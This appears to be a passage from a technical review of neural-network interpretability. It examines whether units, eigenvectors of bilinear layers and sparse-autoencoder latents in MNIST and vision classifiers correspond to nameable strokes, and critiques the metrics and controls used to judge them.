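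They trained 120 of these networks on MNIST, each with three units, running each combination of two designs and three values of $\beta$ (1, 5 and 10) 20 times. They did the same with six units on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes that vary in size and position. For each dataset, they then examined the network whose units had the least correlated saliency maps, which should have been the easiest to interpret.

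Even those units were hard to interpret. In the MNIST network, one unit responded to one image but not to a similar one, and several units responded to the same part of another image. In the dSprites network, one unit responded to the inside of a square in one image and only to its edges in another.

They also measured how evenly the units share each pixel, using the entropy $-\sum_j s_j \ln s_j$, where $s_j$ is unit $j$'s share of the pixel's total importance, ignoring signs. The entropy is 0 when only one unit uses the pixel and $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ when three units use it equally. The table shows the rank correlation of each statistic with $\beta$ across the trained networks.

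| Dataset | Change in map correlation as $\beta$ rises | Change in entropy as $\beta$ rises |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.15 | −0.56 |
| dSprites | 0.43 | −0.76 |

With more pressure, the saliency maps became only slightly less correlated on MNIST and more correlated on dSprites. If the MNIST figure covers all 120 networks, a trend that weak would occur by chance about one time in ten. Entropy fell on both datasets, meaning fewer units were sensitive to each pixel. But it stayed fairly close to its maximum, so most pixels still affected several units.

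The entropy might have fallen because a unit became inactive, not because the units specialised. If one of three units becomes inactive and the other two still share every pixel equally, the entropy drops from 1.1 to 0.69. On dSprites, Crabbé and van der Schaar noticed that one unit seemed inactive compared with the others.

They point out that disentangled units need not use different pixels. On dSprites, a shape's edges show both its size and its position. A digit's edges likewise show both its slant and its thickness, so a unit that measured slant perfectly and one that measured thickness perfectly could have very similar saliency maps. People can name both properties, but a penalty on overlapping maps would make a network less likely to learn such a pair.

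### Distinct units without a name

Units can also be distinct without matching any concept people recognise. Suppose the 784 pixels of an MNIST image are divided at random into 16 groups of 49, and each of 16 units computes the total brightness of one group. The units' saliency maps never overlap, because no two units share a pixel. But each unit responds to 49 scattered pixels, and nobody could name what it detects.

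These scattered units would also satisfy two constraints in *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming*, whose method learns yes-or-no concepts and predicts a positive answer when enough of them are present. To make the concepts easier to interpret, the method can penalise each concept for depending on many pixels and each pair of concepts for depending on the same ones. The paper also suggests restricting each concept to one part of the image. That would keep a unit's pixels together, but a unit that uses only the top left corner might not detect a stroke there.

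Units can also be distinct in when they fire. Four units could represent the digits as binary numbers:

| Unit | Fires on |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| Second | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Third | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Fourth | 8, 9 |

Together the four units identify every digit, and each represents a different concept. The first unit's activations are uncorrelated with those of the others. But it responds to odd numbers, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 share no visible shape that the even digits lack. Someone who saw only the ten images that activate it most might still caption them "open shapes" if few of them were 9s.

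### Latents aligned within a digit class

In *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025) use digit labels to organise the units, or latents, of a sparse variational autoencoder. Each latent has a probability $\gamma$ of being active on a given image, and training keeps most latents inactive. Ideally, a latent is active when the digit has some property, and its value then measures how much of that property the digit has. Sangari Abiz and colleagues argue that images of the same digit should therefore activate the same latents, and that differences in handwriting should appear in their values.

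They add a penalty to the sparse autoencoder's usual loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{VSC}} + \lambda L_{\text{JSD}}.$$

$L_{\text{VSC}}$ covers redrawing and sparsity. $L_{\text{JSD}}$ compares pairs of images of the same digit, then averages over pairs and digits. For one latent with activity probabilities $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ on the two images, the penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

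$$H\left(\frac{\gamma_1 + \gamma_2}{2}\right) - \frac{H(\gamma_1) + H(\gamma_2)}{2}, \qquad H(\gamma) = -\gamma\ln\gamma - (1-\gamma)\ln(1-\gamma).$$

This is 0 if the latent is equally likely to be active on both images. It reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, if the latent is certain to be active on one image and inactive on the other.

Sangari Abiz and colleagues test what a latent does by changing its value and watching how the redrawn digit changes. The table shows their results for the MNIST models with and without the new penalty.

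| Latent | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none reported | thickness of all digits |
| 5 | possibly thickness of 4s and 9s | none reported |
| 6 | none reported | height at which the strokes of 4s and 9s cross |
| 18 | rotation of all digits | rotation of all digits |
| 20 | size of the lower circle in 3s and 5s | size of the lower circle in 3s, 5s and 8s |
| 22 | vertical squeezing of all digits | vertical squeezing of all digits |

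Most of these properties are easy to name, and some belong to specific parts of a digit, which makes this one of the more encouraging results on MNIST. But rotation, vertical squeezing and the lower circle appear in both models, so they don't require the penalty. The penalty may have helped with thickness and the crossing point in 4s and 9s. Latent 20 isn't a loop detector, because a 3 or a 5 usually has an open curve at the bottom.

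Sangari Abiz and colleagues also average the activity probabilities for each digit. Images of the same digit activate the same latents much more consistently with the penalty than without it, and they present this as an improvement in interpretability. This is circular, because the penalty trains the network to be consistent in this way. The result shows that the training worked, but a network could be just as consistent with latents that nobody can interpret. For example, it could assign each digit an arbitrary set of active latents, like the binary code above.

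The penalty discourages even some readable latents. Suppose half of all 2s have a loop, and a latent is active on every looped 2 and inactive on every plain 2. About half the pairs of 2s then incur the maximum penalty, for an average of 0.35. A latent that is active on every 2, or on none, incurs no penalty. The network can still represent the loop, but only in the latent's value. Because the penalty pushes the activity probabilities for looped and plain 2s to be the same, a within-class test on this model should compare the latent's values for the two groups.

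The latents that digits share are less circular evidence, because the penalty never compares images of different digits. The average activity pattern for the 9 closely resembles those for the 1, 4 and 7. Shared latents for a stem could explain this, but 4s, 7s and 9s also have ink in many of the same places. The changes in the redrawn digits are not circular evidence either, but they come from changing a latent's value by hand, so they don't show which real images would change it. Correlating latent 2 with the stroke thickness that *Morpho-MNIST* measures would be a simple check of its interpretation on real digits.

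### Training on shapes, and attempts from 2026

A more direct method is to train on the shapes themselves. In an appendix to their work on labelled shapes, Crabbé and van der Schaar outline a loss that would group a layer's activations for images with a concept and separate them from those for images without it. They suggest it for early layers, where their classifiers recovered concepts less accurately, but they did not test it. On MNIST, the concept labels would have to vary among images of the same digit, or the layer could satisfy the loss just by recognising digits.

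Jacquier and colleagues tested their 2026 training method for sparse autoencoders on photographs, using measures that don't require anyone to name what a latent detects. We know of no 2026 work that trains a digit classifier to have readable units and then tests whether those units separate images of the same digit by shape.

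## Directions other than single neurons

One can also look for concepts in weighted combinations of units, without using training constraints to make single units readable. This is worth trying because the last hidden layer of Gilboa and Gur-Ari's wide network separated looped 2s from plain 2s, even though images synthesised for its single units were unreadable.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose one hidden unit outputs $h_1$, the amount of loop in an image, and another outputs $h_2$, the amount of vertical line. The next layer takes weighted sums of the two. Now replace them with

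$$u_1 = 0.71h_1 - 0.71h_2, \qquad u_2 = 0.71h_1 + 0.71h_2.$$

This rotates the activations by 45 degrees. Both new units respond to loops and to lines, so anyone inspecting them would call them polysemantic. But $0.71u_1 + 0.71u_2$ gives back $h_1$, so the next layer can undo the rotation with its own weights. For any rotation $R$ and next-layer weights $W$,

$$Wh = (WR^{-1})(Rh),$$

and the network makes exactly the same predictions. As Shi and colleagues point out, the two features still have perpendicular directions after the rotation, and no information is lost. The units look mixed only because of the choice of coordinates.

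A ReLU partly removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. On an image with a vertical line and no loop, $u_1$ is −0.71, which the ReLU turns into 0. The two outputs are (0, 0) for a blank image, (0.71, 0.71) for a loop, (0, 0.71) for a line and (0, 1.41) for both. No weighted sum of these outputs, with or without a bias, equals the amount of loop in all four cases. The ReLU would have left the values of the original units unchanged.

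*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) describes the units of such a layer as a privileged basis, meaning that other directions can't freely replace them. A privileged unit still need not be easy to interpret, since a network can learn useful mixtures of features. That would explain why single units looked no clearer than random directions in the 2013 comparison on digits.

### Three strokes in two units

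A layer can also hold more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions, at angles of 120 degrees to each other. The features could be a loop with direction (1, 0), a vertical line with direction (−0.5, 0.87) and a horizontal line with direction (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for each feature is the weighted sum along its direction, passed through a ReLU.

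| Strokes in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Loop reading | Vertical reading | Horizontal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical line | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Horizontal line | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loop and vertical line | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds to all three strokes and Unit 2 to both lines, so neither matches a single stroke. The readings are still perfect when the image has only one stroke, because the ReLU removes the negative interference. With two strokes, each reading falls to half. With all three, the activations are the same as for a blank image, so no method of reading them could tell the two images apart.

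Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. An even smaller example shows how much this matters. A single unit outputs the loop minus the line, a ReLU on that output reads the loop, and a ReLU on its negative reads the line. If each stroke is present independently with probability $p$, the reading explains a share

$$1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

of the variation in the loop. This is 0.95 for strokes found in 5% of images, but only 0.33 for strokes found in 40%. Loops occur in at least 40% of digits, since nearly every 0, 6, 8 and 9 has one. A digit network would gain little by storing loops this way, though it might do so for something rare, such as the crossbar of a 7.

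In the same example, the best linear reading explains half the variation no matter how rare the strokes are. A linear classifier can therefore do badly on a feature that a nonlinear one could detect almost perfectly, so the low linear scores for crossings in LeNet-5 don't prove that its layers lack information about crossings.

Mixed units can also arise without superposition. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers in which each class depends on at most about five equally weighted features. They argue that this design rules out superposition in the final features, yet some features in a network trained on photographs of birds and cars responded to both. They separated such features by grouping images according to which ReLU units were on when the feature fired. Every feature that mixed the two collections split correctly into birds and cars. On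 ImageNet, the split features also let the classifier give lists of candidate labels that were 66% as long on average and included the right label equally often. The split used on-off patterns, so it did not require a single direction for each concept. The method could be useful for a digit unit that fires on both loops and diagonal strokes, but they tested it on photographs.

### One matrix for each digit

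Finding a direction usually requires running many images through the network. A bilinear network allows a more direct method because its hidden units multiply two weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU:

$$g_a(x) = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x).$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained such networks on MNIST. A linear layer first converts the pixels to the inputs $x$, and another linear layer converts the hidden units to ten outputs. With $p_{da}$ as the weight from unit $a$ to digit $d$, the total for that digit is

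$$f_d(x) = \sum_a p_{da}(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^{\mathsf T} Q_d\,x, \qquad Q_d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a p_{da}\left(w_a v_a^{\mathsf T} + v_a w_a^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

Each entry of the matrix $Q_d$ gives the weight of one pair of inputs in the total for digit $d$. The order of the inputs in a pair doesn't matter, so averaging each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal makes the matrix symmetric without changing any total. The ten matrices describe everything the bilinear layer contributes to the outputs.

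A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular directions that it stretches without turning. These are its eigenvectors $v_i$, and the amount of stretching is the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. They let us write the digit's total as

$$f_d(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

For example, suppose a digit's total is the product of two pixels, $x_1x_2$, which equals $\tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$. One eigenvector adds to the total when both pixels have ink, and the other subtracts from it when only one does. In general, an eigenvector can only raise the digit's total if its eigenvalue is positive and can only lower it if its eigenvalue is negative. No term combines different eigenvectors, so a researcher can examine them one at a time.

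Each eigenvector can be drawn as an image over the pixels. Pearce and colleagues order the eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues and describe several for the digits 2, 4, 5 and 6.

| Digit | Eigenvector | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | first positive | bottom part of the 2 |
| 5 | first and second positive | horizontal top stroke, in two positions |
| 5 | third and fourth positive | bottom segment |
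| 6 | second positive | the whole digit |
| 4 | first negative | ink that would probably make the digit a 9 |
| 5 | among the negative ones | upward curve at the top right, in place of a horizontal stroke |

Across digits, the top positive eigenvector shows either a curve segment specific to its digit or something like a typical image of the whole digit. In Pearce and colleagues' earlier paper, many eigenvectors for the 0, 2, 3 and 6 resembled whole digits, but that paper ordered them by average activation, which favours those that overlap with more of the image. The ordering can therefore affect whether a network seems to detect parts of digits or whole digits.

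The negative eigenvectors can decide a prediction. Pearce and colleagues examined a badly drawn 5 that matched the positive eigenvectors of the 5, the 6 and the 8 about equally well. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least. The pruned digit networks described earlier also relied on ruling digits out.

### How many eigenvectors the network needs

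A few eigenvectors per digit account for most of the network's accuracy. In a network with 300 inputs to the bilinear layer, Pearce and colleagues kept only the ten eigenvectors per digit with the largest eigenvalues, counting positive and negative together, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The later paper reports that a handful per digit is enough to keep the loss to 0.01%. Few other decompositions of a digit network explain so much of its accuracy with so few directions.

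The eigenvectors are also fairly stable. The top ones had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs of networks of the same size, whereas two random directions in 784 dimensions usually have a similarity below 0.1. In the earlier paper, the top eigenvectors of a network with only 30 inputs to the layer still had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 to those of the 300-input network. This stability shows that the eigenvectors aren't specific to one training run, but not that they are strokes, because a template for a whole digit would be just as stable.

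Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a network with a known task, which was to answer "true" if a digit resembled one particular image of a 1 or that image with black and white reversed. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target image, so the method can recover a pattern that is known to be there.

### Noise during training

Without regularisation, the eigenvectors had large weights on a few pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these weights, and stronger noise made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Dropout had little effect. Shifting the training digits by up to seven pixels produced separate eigenvectors for the same pattern in different places.

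The earlier paper added noise to the inputs of every layer, and validation accuracy rose from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding a penalty on large weights made the pictures even cleaner, but accuracy fell back to its original level. Equally accurate networks can therefore have very different pictures, so readable eigenvectors in one digit network don't guarantee them in another.

The later paper is inconsistent about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. Its main text describes a decrease, but an appendix reports an increase. The appendix seems more reliable because it has the measurements. It calculates the effective number as the square of the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values, divided by the sum of their squares. This gives 4 for four equal eigenvalues and 1 if only one isn't zero. A penalty on large weights reduces this number. The appendix also reports that noise concentrates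 each eigenvector on fewer pixels.

A network trained without noise relied partly on edge pixels, where people would not expect a stroke. Pearce and colleagues used its eigenvectors to build a mask that covered only pixels active in fewer than 1% of images. Adding this mask to test digits lowered accuracy more than adding a randomly shuffled mask did, and made the network choose the intended wrong digit more often.

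### What the eigenvectors leave open

These pictures are some of the clearest evidence of strokes in a digit network, but the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves. No independent raters saw the pictures, and nobody compared the eigenvectors with labelled shapes.

A single eigenvector can also respond to two patterns. Because the formula squares $v_i \cdot x$, an image gets a high value if it overlaps mainly with the positive part of the eigenvector or mainly with the negative part. If it overlaps with both, they cancel. In the earlier paper, the two parts of the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were 1s with different slants. The three images that most activated the first positive eigenvector for the 1 were all 4s, so anyone who ranked images along that direction would have called it a detector for 4s. But it counted towards a 1, and a negative eigenvector that responded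 to horizontal lines probably cancelled its effect on 4s.

The method also starts from the digit outputs, so a loop shared by the 0, 6, 8 and 9 has no direction of its own and could appear in four separate sets of eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues tried to find shared directions by decomposing all ten matrices together. The most important direction separated the 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from digits with a prominent horizontal line, mainly the 5. The next separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. These directions are easy to name, but they group whole classes, so the objection to concept labels assigned to classes also applies to them.

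Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvectors may not each respond to a single concept, and that forcing them to be perpendicular may make them harder to interpret. Two strokes that share many pixels can't both be eigenvectors of the same digit. The approach doesn't apply directly to ordinary ReLU networks, because their totals aren't sums over pairs of inputs.

The first positive eigenvector of the 2 would be a good candidate for the within-class test described earlier, because it matches the bottom of the digit, where looped 2s have their loop. The test would compare $(v_1 \cdot x)^2$ between looped and plain 2s.

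### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

Sparse autoencoders can have far more directions than the layer has units, and the directions need not be perpendicular. They can therefore, in principle, separate features in superposition. In the version that Jacquier and colleagues use, the input $x$ is a vision network's output for one image, and the autoencoder computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\left[\text{ReLU}\left(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\right)\right], \qquad \hat{x} = W_dz + b_d.$$

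TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible.

Their autoencoders have 8,192 latents. They added a penalty on latents that are active on an image but don't make the top $k$, so that each latent is either strongly active or close to zero. For ImageNet, the table shows average class purity and the average MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's activating images are to one another.

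| Vision network | $k$ | MonoSemanticity, standard | MonoSemanticity, with penalty | Purity, standard | Purity, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.220 | 0.278 |
| CLIP | 128 | 0.424 | 0.444 | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| SigLIP2 | 32 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.285 | 0.310 |
| SigLIP2 | 128 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.188 | 0.213 |
| Supervised ViT | 32 | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.244 | 0.384 |
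| Supervised ViT | 128 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

With $k = 32$, a latent fires on an average of about 195 of the 50,000 validation images. The same number of random images would have a purity of about 0.01, so a purity of 0.22 is far above chance, although most of the images still come from other classes. At $k = 32$, the autoencoders also miss a little over a fifth of the variation in the networks' outputs, and the scores don't cover that part.

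Both scores fall as $k$ rises. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* likewise found more latents with high MonoSemanticity scores when fewer latents were active per image or when the autoencoder had more latents. Choosing $k$ by these scores could favour the wrong setting on digits. If only one latent can be active on each image, it has to represent the whole digit, and its activating images will look very similar.

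*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* shows how much the choice of encoder can inflate the MonoSemanticity score. It reports an average similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. A latent that fired equally strongly on random images would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP, which many people would read as a sign of a coherent concept.

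To avoid a separate encoder, the same paper proposes the Tversky Monosemanticity Score. It describes each image by the set $B$ of latents that are more active on it than they are on average in training. For two images $i$ and $j$, the similarity is

$$\frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cap B_j| + \alpha|B_i \setminus B_j| + \beta|B_j \setminus B_i|}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the values used in the paper, this is the number of latents active on both images divided by the number active on at least one. A latent's score is the average of this ratio over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which the latent is active. The rank correlation between these scores and the MonoSemanticity score exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations for DINOv3, and varied more for CLIP.

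### Scores that favour whole classes

Class purity directly rewards latents that match classes. The other two scores don't use labels, but they compare whole images, so they can also favour a latent for a class over a latent for a part. The paper on the Tversky score gives the example that a latent for bird wings would score well because wings usually appear with beaks and feathers. A latent for a part that appears in many different settings would score worse.

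Loops are a part that several digits share. Suppose every 0, 6, 8 and 9 activates the same loop latent and three latents specific to its digit. Two 9s then share all four latents and have a similarity of 1, while a 9 and a 6 share one latent out of seven, for a similarity of 0.14. If the four digits are equally common, a quarter of the image pairs that activate the loop latent show the same digit, so its score is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.14 \approx 0.36$. This is about a third of the score of a latent that fires only on 9s, which is 1, even though the loop latent responds perfectly to one visual concept.

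None of the three scores can therefore show that an autoencoder has found strokes.

### Different dictionary sizes

The person training a sparse autoencoder chooses its number of latents, called the dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that this choice changes which features appear. They illustrate this with images of three shapes in three colours. A small autoencoder can use six latents, one for each shape and one for each colour, so a blue square activates two. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The pressure for sparsity favours the nine latents, although they are less basic than the six.

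The same could happen with digits. A small autoencoder might have one latent for an upper loop and another for a stem, while a larger one might have a single latent for the two together, essentially a 9. Neither set would be wrong, but a researcher could conclude from one that the network detects parts and from the other that it detects whole digits.

Leask and colleagues tested the idea on language models. They used eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed information. Others made it worse because they duplicated latents already there. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into several, including latents for scientists, Germany and famous people.

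Accurate reconstruction doesn't show which set of directions is right either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two types of autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variation but closely matched only three of the directions. Another type recovered nearly all of them, so the failure depends on the autoencoder's design.

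Despite their criticism of autoencoders, Leask and colleagues say they may still be useful if people choose the size that suits their task. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to find or edit a particular feature. It helps less in deciding whether a digit network has stroke detectors, because the answer shouldn't depend on the size of the autoencoder. A researcher should at least check whether the same stroke latents appear at several sizes.

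Some newer methods may depend less on this choice. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 method that splits a language model's weights, instead of its activations, into simple components. It used between about 6,500 and 7,000 components when the number available varied eightfold. However, a search could find supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output.

### Networks with random weights

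Features found by a sparse autoencoder could come from the input data instead of from what the network learned. To check this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random input vector every time a word or word fragment occurred.

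For 100 latents per autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of the text that activated each latent. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples activated the latent. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random weights. They were close to chance only with the random input vectors. A latent can therefore have an accurate description even if the network has learned nothing.

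Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific words, while those from the trained networks fired on a wider range of words in later layers. The average score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. They suggest that random networks may preserve structure already in the text, or even make activations sparser.

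Other experiments have found clear differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which description scores separated trained from random one-layer language models. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a network trained on chess moves, where the true position of every piece is known. Reconstructing the board from selected latents gave a score of 0.85 for the trained network and 0.01 for a random one. However, a linear classifier on the random network scored 0.89 at detecting whether castling was still allowed, because this is related to how far the game has progressed. Known labels make the control more informative, but a high score can still mislead if the label is easy to predict from the input.

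Nobody seems to have run this control on sparse autoencoder latents from a digit classifier. It could matter even more for digits than for language, because a layer with random weights keeps much of the similarity between images of the same digit. An autoencoder trained on such a layer would probably have some latents that fire mostly on 1s or mostly on 0s.

The control would take little compute. A researcher could train one autoencoder on a hidden layer of the trained classifier, another on the same layer with random weights, and a third on the raw pixels, all with the same dictionary size and the same $k$, then score each with the within-class test on 2s and 4s. If the autoencoder trained on the classifier's learned layer scored no better than the other two, the loop latents would reflect the shapes of the digits rather than anything the classifier had learned.
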